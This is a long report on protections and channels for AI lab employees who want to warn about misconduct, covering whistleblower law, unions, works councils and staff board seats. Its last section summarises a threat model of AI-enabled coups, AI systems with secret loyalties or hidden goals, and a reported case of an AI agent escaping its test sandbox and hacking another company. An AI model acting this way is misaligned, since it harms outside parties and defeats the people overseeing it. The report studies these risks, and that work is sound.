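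In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A national authority that receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and tell the whistleblower within three months what it is doing. If it does nothing in that time, or if the danger to the public is imminent, the whistleblower can go to the press without losing protection. The whistleblower needs a European court to enforce that right, so the directive is of little use to someone a lab dismisses in California, and no US law gives AI employees a comparable right.

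A 1998 British law protects workers, including Google DeepMind's London staff, who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even when nobody has broken the law. Britain has no regulator for advanced AI that could receive such a report.

### Who and what the laws leave out

Contractors do much of the labs' safety testing, but California's whistleblower laws protect only employees, and SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators either. The federal proposals would protect contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment to the defence bill added them, but according to Legal 500, the original bill already covered them.

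Conduct can also be dangerous without being illegal or catastrophic as SB 53 defines it. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate events, which might not count because no single incident would kill more than 50. The definition also excludes a person using a model to commit murder or theft, however many victims there are, because a human is directing the model. An employee could still report those crimes under the general law. But an executive who used a model to gain influence by legal means would not be committing a crime that an employee could report.

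Classified work is the hardest case. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An engineer with a security clearance may normally discuss classified information only with other cleared people who need to know it. In practice, a warning would go to the Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates misconduct there, or to the intelligence committees in Congress.

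### What each recipient can do

| Recipient | What an employee may tell them | Can they judge a claim about AI? | What they can compel | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or hotline | Almost anything | Usually | Whatever senior leaders allow | Days to months |
| Company's board | Almost anything | With advice | Anything inside the company | Hours, if directors agree |
| Outside evaluator | What the company permits | Yes | Nothing | Weeks |
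| State attorney general | Suspected breaches of the law; catastrophic danger | With outside experts | Documents, testimony; can sue | Months to years |
| SEC | Suspected fraud on investors | The finances, less so the AI | Documents, testimony; can impose penalties | Often years |
| European AI Office | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Yes | Documents, access to models, restrictions, fines | Months |
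| Member of Congress | Unclassified evidence, with uncertain protection | Seldom | Nothing alone; a committee can subpoena | Days for publicity, months for a hearing |
| Court | Evidence in a lawsuit | With expert witnesses | Evidence, damages, orders | Days for an emergency order, otherwise years |
| Press | Nothing confidential, in most cases | Depends on the reporter | Nothing | Days to months |

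The people with the most relevant knowledge mostly have the least independent power to act on a warning. The main exception is the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on the most capable models and has its own technical staff. Since August 2026 it has been able to order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and to fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The office opened an encrypted, anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

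### Inside the company

SB 53 requires a large developer to let covered staff report anonymously, to update them every month on how it is responding, and to share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The company may, but doesn't have to, leave out an officer or director whom a report accuses. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could have the channel run by its in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive who later becomes the subject of a report. The company may also try to work out who sent an anonymous report.

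SB 53 lets an employee use the channel if she acts in good faith, but it protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. If she sincerely reports a danger on weak evidence and her manager guesses who she is, the law may not protect her.

The labs' own policies differ mainly in how they handle a report about someone senior:

- OpenAI lets staff go to a manager, to its legal or personnel teams, or to an anonymous hotline. Its published policy forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies.
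- Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 set up anonymous reports to the executive responsible for that policy, and promised a way to reach directors if the report was about that executive. This covers breaches of the safety policy, which is a narrower subject than misconduct in general.
- Google relies on its general code of conduct and helpline, and is not known to have published a reporting policy specifically for AI risks.

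All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice for the most capable models. Its drafters said one sign of a healthy attitude to risk is that a company doesn't retaliate against people who tell the authorities about serious risks. Sayidali and colleagues would rather rely on statutes, partly because companies can send disputes to private arbitration. The federal proposals would stop companies from requiring arbitration in advance.

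Directors have more power than anyone else on the list, and OpenAI has a board committee for safety and security that can hold back a model's release. But its members can act only on information that reaches them, and their power over releases wouldn't stop an executive from using an unreleased model for his own purposes.

### Outside evaluators

METR and Redwood Research employ people who could read a lab's internal records and recognise a problem that a lawyer would miss. The rules on employee disclosures are also least clear for these two organisations, as the October dismissals showed. SB 53 does not protect a message to METR, even when it would protect a complaint to a manager about the same danger.

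Anthropic's agreement with METR is the more generous of the two that are publicly known in any detail. According to the Hindustan Times, METR's staff get office space, hardware and access to internal tools, and Anthropic has told its employees that they should share information with them, except in categories such as model designs. An Anthropic engineer who tells METR about a failed safety test is therefore doing what her employer asked, while an OpenAI engineer first has to check which conversations the company has approved.

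Evaluators can't make a company hand over anything, and they need its consent to publish confidential findings. After OpenAI let METR and Redwood assess its safety systems in a pilot, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. An evaluator who publishes without consent would probably lose access to every lab. Under the White House Accord, companies promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Koch and his co-authors object that under a voluntary system a company shares what it wants and hides the rest.

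The Illinois audits could strengthen evaluators' position from 2028, because the developer will no longer be able to refuse an audit altogether. It will still choose and pay the auditor, although the law sets standards for competence and conflicts of interest.

### Officials and legislators

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's attorney general runs a hotline for people who suspect a breach of state or federal law. His office passes calls to the responsible agency. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from public-records requests, but the law doesn't promise the employee anonymity or set a deadline for acting on a report. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

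The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a power over OpenAI that they lack over Anthropic and Google, because a charity controls OpenAI. They supervise charities and can investigate whether someone is using a charity's assets for private benefit.

The federal government has specialists who test AI models, but it relies on companies to volunteer them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Trump's executive order of 2 June provides for up to 30 days of government access to a new model before the developer gives it to other partners, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory reviews by the National Security Agency, and argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. Under current rules, an official who hears that a lab is misusing an unreleased model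 can ask to see it, but the lab can decline.

Members of Congress can draw wide attention to a warning, but a single member can't compel a company to answer questions about it. When members asked OpenAI whether there had been other incidents like the one at Hugging Face, it refused to say, according to Koch and his co-authors. A committee majority can issue subpoenas, and from January 2027 Democrats will control the committees in both chambers. Senator Ed Markey has jokingly suggested that they will issue many, Lau and colleagues report. Employees should take legal advice before writing to a senator, because SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", which may not include members of Congress.

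### Organisations that help whistleblowers

Several nonprofits help employees before they decide whom to warn. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Karl Koch founded, lets insiders ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential details. An engineer can use it to learn whether specialists outside her company would find a result as alarming as she does. The initiative also refers people to lawyers. Whistleblower Aid, whose lawyers represented Frances Haugen, takes on cases itself.

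Psst.org, which Koch's co-author Amber Scorah helped found, tries to help employees coordinate. An employee can leave an encrypted account of their concerns in a digital safe and ask the organisation to act on it only if someone else deposits a similar one. Like a confidential petition, this works only if enough people at the same company know about the safe and trust it.

None of these groups can force a company to do anything, and a court could order some of them to reveal what an employee told them. An employee's conversations with her own lawyer are normally privileged, and federal law lets her show the lawyer trade secrets in confidence in order to report a suspected crime.

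### A worked example

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the computers that run her lab's unreleased models. In September she notices that an account in an executive's office is sending the newest model thousands of requests every night. She can't read the requests, but the file names include the name of a US Senate candidate whom the executive supports. He may be using the model to write personalised messages to voters, or he may be running an approved test of how persuasive the model is, which labs do carry out.

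The employee could start with her manager, who can find out within a day whether anyone approved a test. The easiest way is to ask the executive's office. The executive then knows that someone has noticed, and can produce an approval or delete the records.

The anonymous hotline avoids that conversation, but only a few people can see the logs, so he could probably guess who reported him. If the company's lawyers run the hotline and work for him, his subordinates will investigate him. SB 53 doesn't prevent this or forbid the company from showing him the report. The directors might not see it until after the election.

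A director could order the company that evening to preserve the logs and suspend the account. This is the fastest effective route if the executive is someone like the head of sales. If he is the chief executive and has helped to choose the directors, they may believe him over the employee, as George Shultz believed Elizabeth Holmes at Theranos.

METR's staff could probably tell a persuasion test from a political campaign by reading a sample of the requests. But the employee may not have permission to share a sample, and if the company has limited METR's work to the risks of the models, an executive's politics may fall outside that work.

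To report him to officials, she first has to find a breach of the law. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover this case, since a person is directing the model and nobody is likely to die. But federal law forbids companies to contribute to candidates for Congress, and free use of an expensive model could count as a contribution. If she reasonably believes the company is breaking that law, California's general whistleblower law protects her when she reports it to a government agency. She could also check whether the lab's safety framework restricts the internal use of unreleased models. If it does, he may have caused the company to breach SB 53.

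The state attorney general would probably pass the election question to federal authorities. The Federal Election Commission can investigate only if four of its six members vote to, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Justice Department can move faster if it wants to. Neither is likely to finish before November. The SEC would look at whether investors had lost money and would have little interest in a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

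The European AI Office would understand the evidence, and the EU's code of practice lists large-scale manipulation as a serious risk. But the AI Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the European market, and this model is unreleased and aimed at American voters. A senator could raise the matter in public within days, but one from the candidate's party would have little reason to, and one from the other party would look partisan. A court could order the company to preserve its logs, but someone with a legal claim would have to ask, and the employee has no claim unless the company punishes her.

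A newspaper could publish before the election. A careful reporter would want a second source and would ask the executive for comment, which would warn him. California law would not protect the engineer if she gave the reporter confidential records, and the lab could dismiss her for it.

Her best course is probably to see a lawyer first, then write to both a director with no ties to the executive and the state attorney general on the same day, asking each to have the logs preserved. The director can act quickly, and will find it harder to drop the matter if the attorney general also has the letter. If the executive controls the board, she can rely only on the attorney general, and her report stalls until his office gets a subpoena answered.

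The case is harder if federal officials are helping the executive. A report to the Justice Department could then reach the people the employee suspects. The company might also claim that the work falls under a federal contract, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with one. Officials might also ask the lab to dismiss her. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate has considered a bill to protect contractors and other whistleblowers when a federal employee orders the reprisal.

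The state attorney general is more useful in this case, because Californians elect him and the president can't remove him. If officials have classified the project, however, she could commit a crime by telling him, a journalist or an evaluator without a clearance. An inspector general could lawfully listen, but the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025. The intelligence committees in Congress could also listen, but how useful they are depends on who chairs them. From January 2027 a Democrat will chair each committee while a Republican is president, so she could tell someone who can issue subpoenas and doesn't depend on the administration. She would not have had that option in the previous two years, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers.

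## Unions, works councils and board seats for staff

An engineer who suspects an executive of misusing a model has to work out whom to tell. An elected staff representative is better placed, because managers must by law answer her questions on some subjects and may not punish her for asking. She also keeps her role after a crisis has passed. OpenAI's staff forced out most of the board in 2023, but they are not known to have formed a lasting organisation that could question the next one.

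### What each kind of representative can demand

A union is an association of employees, independent of the employer, that negotiates over pay and working conditions and can call a strike. A works council is a body that all the staff of a workplace elect, whether or not they belong to a union. It has a right to be informed and consulted, and managers need its consent on a few subjects, but it can't call strikes. Staff-elected directors sit on the company's board and vote on its strategy. Codetermination is the usual name for works councils and staff directors together, and Germany has the best-known system.

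| | Union | German works council | German staff directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May demand | Negotiation over pay and conditions | Information; consent on matters such as working hours and software that monitors staff | The same information and vote as other directors |
| If managers refuse | Strike | Arbitration or a labour court | Vote against them, usually in a minority |
| Say over what a product is used for | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | Very little | Yes, but the owners' side can outvote them |

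German companies have a supervisory board that appoints and dismisses the executives. Employees elect a third of its members in companies with more than 500 staff and half in those with more than 2,000, but the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, has a second vote to break ties.

A works council might have helped the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. In Germany, an employer must tell the council its reasons before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. The council usually can't prevent the dismissal, but people outside management would have heard OpenAI's reasons in advance and could have checked whether the company had tolerated the same conduct in others.

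### What exists at the AI companies

OpenAI does not recognise any union, and no union is known to represent the people who build models at Anthropic or Meta. About 14,000 unionised security officers in California, including those at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, authorised a strike in September 2026, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The officers work for security contractors, so a strike would put little pressure on a lab over its models.

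Microsoft agreed in 2022 to stay neutral if employees of a game company it was buying wanted to unionise, and has since recognised several unions of game developers. One of them, at the studio group ZeniMax, won a promise in 2023 that Microsoft would give notice of uses of AI that might affect members' work. These unions don't represent Microsoft's AI researchers.

Google employees started the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021. It accepts contractors as well as employees, but Google has not recognised it and so doesn't have to negotiate with it. In July 2026 the union delivered a petition with more than 4,500 signatures asking Google to improve severance pay and offer voluntary departures before compulsory layoffs. KALW's *Google workers are demanding job security protections* (2026) quotes a member as saying that the senior executives were all out and their doors were locked. TechSpot's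 *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* reports the union's claim that Google has offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 people since the campaign began. Google may have wanted to shrink its workforce that way anyway.

Engineers at the labs have mostly organised informally. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) described encrypted chats and private dinners after Coxon's resignation, and a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an unofficial project to win stronger safeguards. Anthropic's staff may be slower to organise. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that they are more "Dario-pilled", meaning devoted to their chief executive, but that some support organising because they worry about corporate governance changes that would centralise power. This account is second-hand, from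 someone campaigning for a union at another company.

### The vote at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London office has come closest to a recognised union. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would make the CWU and a second union, Unite, the official negotiators for at least 1,000 staff. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this would be the first union at a leading AI lab. Only people who had already joined the CWU voted, so Google's spokesperson could say there had been "no vote to unionise", as reported in Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

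Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the organisers wanted Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI, restore the weapons pledge it withdrew in 2025, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), an employee said that Google had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and that if it ignored the union too, staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini.

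Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the public body that mediates in British labour disputes, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", the only three subjects on which British law can compel an employer to negotiate. By December the organisers were preparing for a ballot of about 1,200 staff, and managers were arguing, according to Steinhorn, that a union could not negotiate over which contracts or technologies people work on. The law does not compel employers to negotiate over those subjects, but an employer and a union can agree to discuss any subject.

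The demand for a right to refuse could be the most useful of the four, partly because the law might protect a strike for it. In 1977 a British broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the Cup Final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute, so the law did not protect the union. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have been one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. Similarly, a strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract would probably be unprotected, but a strike for a contractual right to refuse military projects would have a better chance. A judge in a later case doubted that a union could convert a political dispute in this way, so the DeepMind staff would need good legal advice before trying it.

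Steinhorn reports that the unions need only more votes in favour than against to win. If half of the 1,200 took part, 301 people could bring in a union for everyone, though the organisers hope for a higher turnout. But well-paid developers sometimes vote no. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports that staff at the British studios of Rockstar, which makes the Grand Theft Auto games, rejected recognition in November 2026 by 75.3% to 24.7%, on a turnout of 93.2%. Contested applications can also take a long time. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) records that the CWU applied to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025 and lost in June 2026.

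DeepMind's organisers avoid depending on a leader, an idea they took from a Serbian student movement with no public figurehead. The two who spoke to Steinhorn did so anonymously. Market Basket's directors stopped a revolt in 2025 partly by suspending the likely organisers first, which is harder when managers don't know who they are. DeepMind's staff also have unusual bargaining power because the company has trouble replacing researchers.

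Recent changes in British law help unions to reach the rest of the staff. Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after Parliament gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026). From January 2027, British employers must also tell their workers that they may join a union, and may not add their own arguments against joining (Lewis Silkin, *Informing Workers About Their Right To Join A Trade Union*, 2026).

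### The limits of American labour law

American employees have some legal protection even without a recognised union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities", in which two or more employees act together for their "mutual aid or protection". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that this is enough for AI researchers, who could form an "OpenAI Research Council" without asking the government for recognition. It also argues that a lab would negotiate with a dozen top researchers who threatened to leave, whatever the law required.

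He may be right about a dozen, but the law does not protect many senior researchers. The Act excludes supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, assign or direct other employees. In 1974 the Supreme Court also excluded managers who shape company policy, and in 1980 it applied this to Yeshiva University's professors because they decided matters such as courses, grading and admissions. Giving researchers a large say in which experiments to run may therefore strengthen a lab's argument that they are managers. A team leader like Hubinger or Marks would probably count as a supervisor, so Anthropic could legally dismiss him for organising.

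The second limit is that the dispute must concern employees' interests as workers. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected employees who distributed a newsletter about the minimum wage and other political issues, because those issues affected them as workers. It warned that some causes would be too remote from employees' interests to qualify. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, denied protection to nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about the heat in the building, because they had acted for the patients, not themselves.

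An engineer who objects that her model will help choose targets for air strikes is in much the same position as those employees. After the sit-ins over Project Nimbus, workers dismissed by Google complained to the Board that the company had punished about 50 people for protected activity. HR NEWS reported in late 2026 that no outcome was publicly known. The Board might have ruled against them anyway because they had occupied offices, so their case may not settle how it would treat people who protest more quietly.

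Employees can present many safety issues as workplace issues. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of whistleblower protection, the staffing of safety teams, and the automation of AI research, which would put researchers out of work. Employees can also strike over issues unrelated to their working conditions, but their employer may then dismiss them. Even a recognised union can't make an American company negotiate over which customers it serves. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business, and the choice of customers is probably even further from the subjects a union can make an employer negotiate.

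The law also makes a works council difficult to create. The Act forbids employers to set up or dominate an organisation that deals with them on behalf of staff, a rule meant to stop companies from creating unions they control. Volkswagen wanted a German-style council at its factory in Tennessee, and its lawyers thought this rule meant it needed a union first, but the workers voted against the union by 712 to 626 in 2014. Amodei or Altman could not appoint a staff council to negotiate over working conditions, even with good intentions.

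Unions might be able to coordinate limits on AI development across companies when the companies themselves can't. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down, according to two people cited by the Irish Times. Astral Codex Ten suggests that OpenAI employees who opposed a less readable type of model could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to strike if Anthropic built it first. American law exempts many union activities from antitrust rules, but the Supreme Court held in 1965 that a union loses the exemption if it conspires with one group of employers to impose terms on others. The plan would therefore become riskier if OpenAI's leaders encouraged it.

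### Research on staff directors

The best evidence on staff directors comes from a 1994 change in German law. Until then, even small stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. Parliament exempted those with fewer than 500 employees, but only if they had incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, so older companies had to keep their staff directors. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies on either side of the date. To separate the effect of the law from that of a company's age, they also looked at limited-liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

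They found that staff directors had no effect on wages or on workers' share of income. If anything, the companies with staff directors invested more, although many economists had expected owners to invest less if employees could claim part of the return.

In 1991, Finland gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation on boards or similar bodies. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared these companies with smaller ones before and after the law. The law didn't reduce voluntary departures, although Hirschman's theory implies that employees with a voice should be less likely to leave. Companies' productivity and chances of survival improved slightly, and employees gained a little job security at most. Interviews and surveys suggested that the representatives mainly helped managers and staff share information, and didn't give staff much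 power.

Both results are discouraging for anyone who wants staff directors to restrain a lab's leaders. Staff directors with a third of the votes lose whenever the other directors agree. But the economists measured pay, investment and departures, and a director who prevented one terrible decision in 30 years would barely affect those averages. Employees of a small German manufacturer may also have had little reason to oppose its strategy. Information is more useful to the staff of a lab whose leaders are hiding something, if it reaches the staff representatives.

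### Volkswagen's labour directors

Volkswagen's employees had much more power than the staff of those companies. Their representatives held 10 of the 20 seats on the supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, which also had reasons to protect local jobs, held two more. A special law requires a two-thirds majority of the board to build or move a factory, so the employee representatives can block such a decision alone.

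This power did not stop the emissions fraud. The supervisory board got most of its information from the executives it oversaw, and the engineers who knew about the software worked several levels below. The board's labour members are not known to have discovered the fraud on their own. Ferdinand Piëch, the former chairman, reportedly told prosecutors that in early 2015 he had passed on a warning about American emissions to several directors, including Bernd Osterloh, the head of the works council. The directors denied it.

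In April 2015, a year after managers had learned of the damaging road tests, Piëch tried to push out the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The labour directors sided with Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned. Berthold Huber, a former leader of the metalworkers' union, became acting chairman. When the scandal broke that September, Winterkorn stepped down, and the board's leading members, who had had only a few days to find out, announced that he had known nothing of the manipulation. German prosecutors later charged him with fraud, which he denied, and in 2021 he agreed to pay Volkswagen about €11 million over breaches of his duty of care.

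Labour directors have been far more willing to confront executives over jobs. Herbert Diess, a later chief executive, angered them in 2021 by discussing the loss of up to 30,000 jobs. They fought him, and the board removed him the following year, though delays to the company's software also counted against him. In 2015 they had defended the chief executive, who got on well with the works council.

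Managers had also bought the loyalty of a staff representative. Klaus Volkert, Osterloh's predecessor, received nearly €2 million in secret bonuses and went to prison after a court convicted him in 2008. Any scheme for staff directors at an AI lab would need rules on their pay, because the lab could give them shares worth millions.

### Staff directors and staff votes at a lab

In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed that employees elect at least 40% of the directors of every American company with more than $1 billion in revenue. Her bill, the Accountable Capitalism Act, would also have required 75% of directors and 75% of shareholders to approve political spending. Congress never passed it. If it had, the other directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet could still have outvoted the staff directors on ordinary decisions, but the staff directors could have blocked political spending by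 voting together.

A lab could give its staff a board seat without waiting for Congress to act. Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are incorporated, lets a company's charter give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Anthropic already has a separate class of employee shares, which vote only on limited matters, and could in principle let their holders elect a director. The people who control a lab would have to agree to such a change, and they could later try to reverse it unless the charter required the employees' consent.

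United Airlines employees accepted lower pay in 1994 in return for 55% of the company and three of its twelve board seats. In 1998 the airline's president, who was expected to become chief executive, left after the unions opposed him. So American staff directors backed by strong unions could influence who ran a company. But the main dispute was still about pay, and the airline went bankrupt in 2002.

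A staff vote on a short list of serious decisions would be a smaller change. Volkswagen's two-thirds rule is a useful model because it stops executives from taking a specific decision without wider support. At a lab, the list might include abolishing the board's safety committee, changing who controls the company, or giving an outside body unrestricted use of an unreleased model.

Such a vote should be secret, unlike the OpenAI staff letter of 2023. In a secret ballot nobody has to wait for colleagues to go first, so Granovetter's thresholds matter much less. Employees would still need to know what they were voting on. OpenAI's staff would probably have backed Altman in a secret ballot too, because few of them had seen the evidence against him.

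Leaders would object that employees might use such powers mainly to protect their own pay. Signatures from Google's staff give this some support, with 4,500 for job security in July 2026 and about 600 on the Pentagon petition that spring. But the comparison is unfair to the Pentagon petitioners, who had much less time and no established union behind them. A union that begins with pay can also take up other issues later, when it will have more members.

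Confidentiality rules normally prevent a director elected by staff from telling them about a secret project, and in Germany disclosing a company's secrets can be a crime. An engineer can still bring evidence to her. This counts as reporting inside the company, and the engineer doesn't have to wonder whether the chief executive chose her. The director can then demand records and force the board to discuss them, although the other directors may already have settled the matter without her.

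## Would employees notice and stop a covert power grab?

A director elected by staff can demand a company's records, but only if something has made her suspicious. A covert power grab is a secret attempt by a few people to take control of a company, a state or something larger without lawful authority. There is no public evidence that the leader of any AI lab has tried one, so evidence on whether employees would stop it has to come from smaller secrets at the labs, a psychology experiment and the history of coups.

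### How AI could replace the people who might refuse

People who seize power have always needed helpers, such as soldiers to hold buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do the helpers' work, so a leader would no longer need their consent. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, which was far beyond any system available when they wrote. They think the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

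A lab's leaders could replace engineers with AI systems that do what they are told. In one scenario, engineers want the system that will replace senior staff to have ethical limits as well as legal ones, but managers persuade the company that this would hurt productivity. The resulting AI workforce will carry out an unethical order as long as it is legal, and the engineers have no chance to refuse because the order no longer goes to them.

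Leaders could also give an AI system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Employees might test and sell such a system without knowing whom it served. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, few people would be able to see the loyalty pass from one generation to the next.

Finally, a few executives could keep the most capable models to themselves, citing security or productivity. Employees who can't use a model can't easily judge what someone could do with it. Forethought expects that employees would struggle to prevent this even if they wanted to.

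Hadshar told Qureshi, a podcast host, that anyone who wants to launch a coup or run a company like Amazon currently needs many people to cooperate, which limits how extreme the project can be. She added that workers own their labour, which nobody can confiscate. She expects both limits to weaken as AI takes over more work, perhaps without any dramatic moment. Elections might continue while a few people who control AI make the important decisions. If the change is that gradual, employees may never receive an order that is obviously the one to refuse.

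A leader who relied on AI systems would have to trust them, and that trust might be misplaced. AI systems with hidden goals of their own might help with a coup and later take power from the person who ordered it. That risk might deter a cautious leader, but employees can't count on their chief executive being cautious.

### What staff can see

OpenAI's staff took days to discover that the company's own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody is thought to have been hiding it. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report based largely on unnamed sources, gives this sequence:

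- Around 9 July, an agent tried to break out of its isolated test environment.
- From 11 to 13 July, it was inside Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it.
- On 18 and 19 July, OpenAI employees found clues in the company's logs.
- On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agent had breached its systems when it made its announcement. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI often runs several tests at once, and that these produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. OpenAI said Reuters' report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify any. The evidence was in the logs, but nobody had connected it with the attack.

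Some employees noticed a related problem more than six weeks before the attack, but that did not prevent it. By 26 May, models under test had used a software flaw to reach the open internet, and an internal team saw it happen, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

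Employees would find it harder to spot an AI system working secretly for an executive, who could say the work was authorised or restrict who could read the logs. But the Hugging Face case also gives some reason for hope. Once OpenAI's staff knew roughly what to look for, they found it within days, though only because the company had kept records of what its agents did.

Leaders can also act outside the company, where most employees have no records to search. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly pitching a draft AI bill to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and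 no other federal agency could halt a model's development or use. Wiblin added that an order blocking a model would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The bill would also override state rules on audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

This was ordinary lobbying, not a power grab. Anthropic said the bill was based on a policy framework it had already published, and the draft would have required developers to maintain protections for whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a rival bill in the House. But the episode shows how a company can try to change who is able to stop it without most of its staff having a say. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the draft with a small number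 of congressional offices, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic hasn't said how many of its employees had seen the draft.

An outsider had to alert employees to Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill. Zvi wrote *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* in a hurry partly "so Anthropic employees can look into this and ask questions". Within days, Cimino had promised to revise the part about state laws. Outside critics had certainly pressed for this, but it isn't public whether employees had too.

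The public learned of the draft after Anthropic had taken it to lawmakers, whose votes it would need to pass a law. Politico had three sources who knew about the lobbying. A leader who needed no one outside the company would not run the risk of outsiders revealing the plan.

### The chance of a leak

A simple formula shows why the number of people who know a secret matters so much. If each of n insiders has a chance p of revealing it in a given year, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

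1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 2% a year:

| Insiders | Leak within one year | Leak within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 33% | 70% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.8% |

If AI systems let a leader carry out a project with five people instead of a hundred, a leak becomes far less likely, even though the five are no more loyal than the hundred would have been. Using AI to finish in three months instead of a year also lowers the risk, to about 40% for a hundred insiders.

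The 2% is only an illustration, and the best-known attempt to measure p produced a figure about 5,000 times smaller. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes studied three secrets that had eventually come out: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee study in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's unreliable forensic analysis of hair. He estimated that each insider had about a four-in-a-million chance per year of exposing the secret. At that rate, a hundred insiders would leak within a year about once in 2,500 cases. Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing, which would have involved about 400,000 people, could not have stayed secret even if they were all this discreet.

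Critics found several problems with his estimate. He counted the agency's entire workforce of more than 30,000 as insiders, although most of them probably knew nothing about the programme. If far fewer people knew, each was much more likely to talk than he estimated. But he also used only secrets that came out, which makes people look more likely to talk than they are. These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. His formula also showed that, for conspiracies whose members gradually died, the chance of having already been exposed fell over time, which is impossible.

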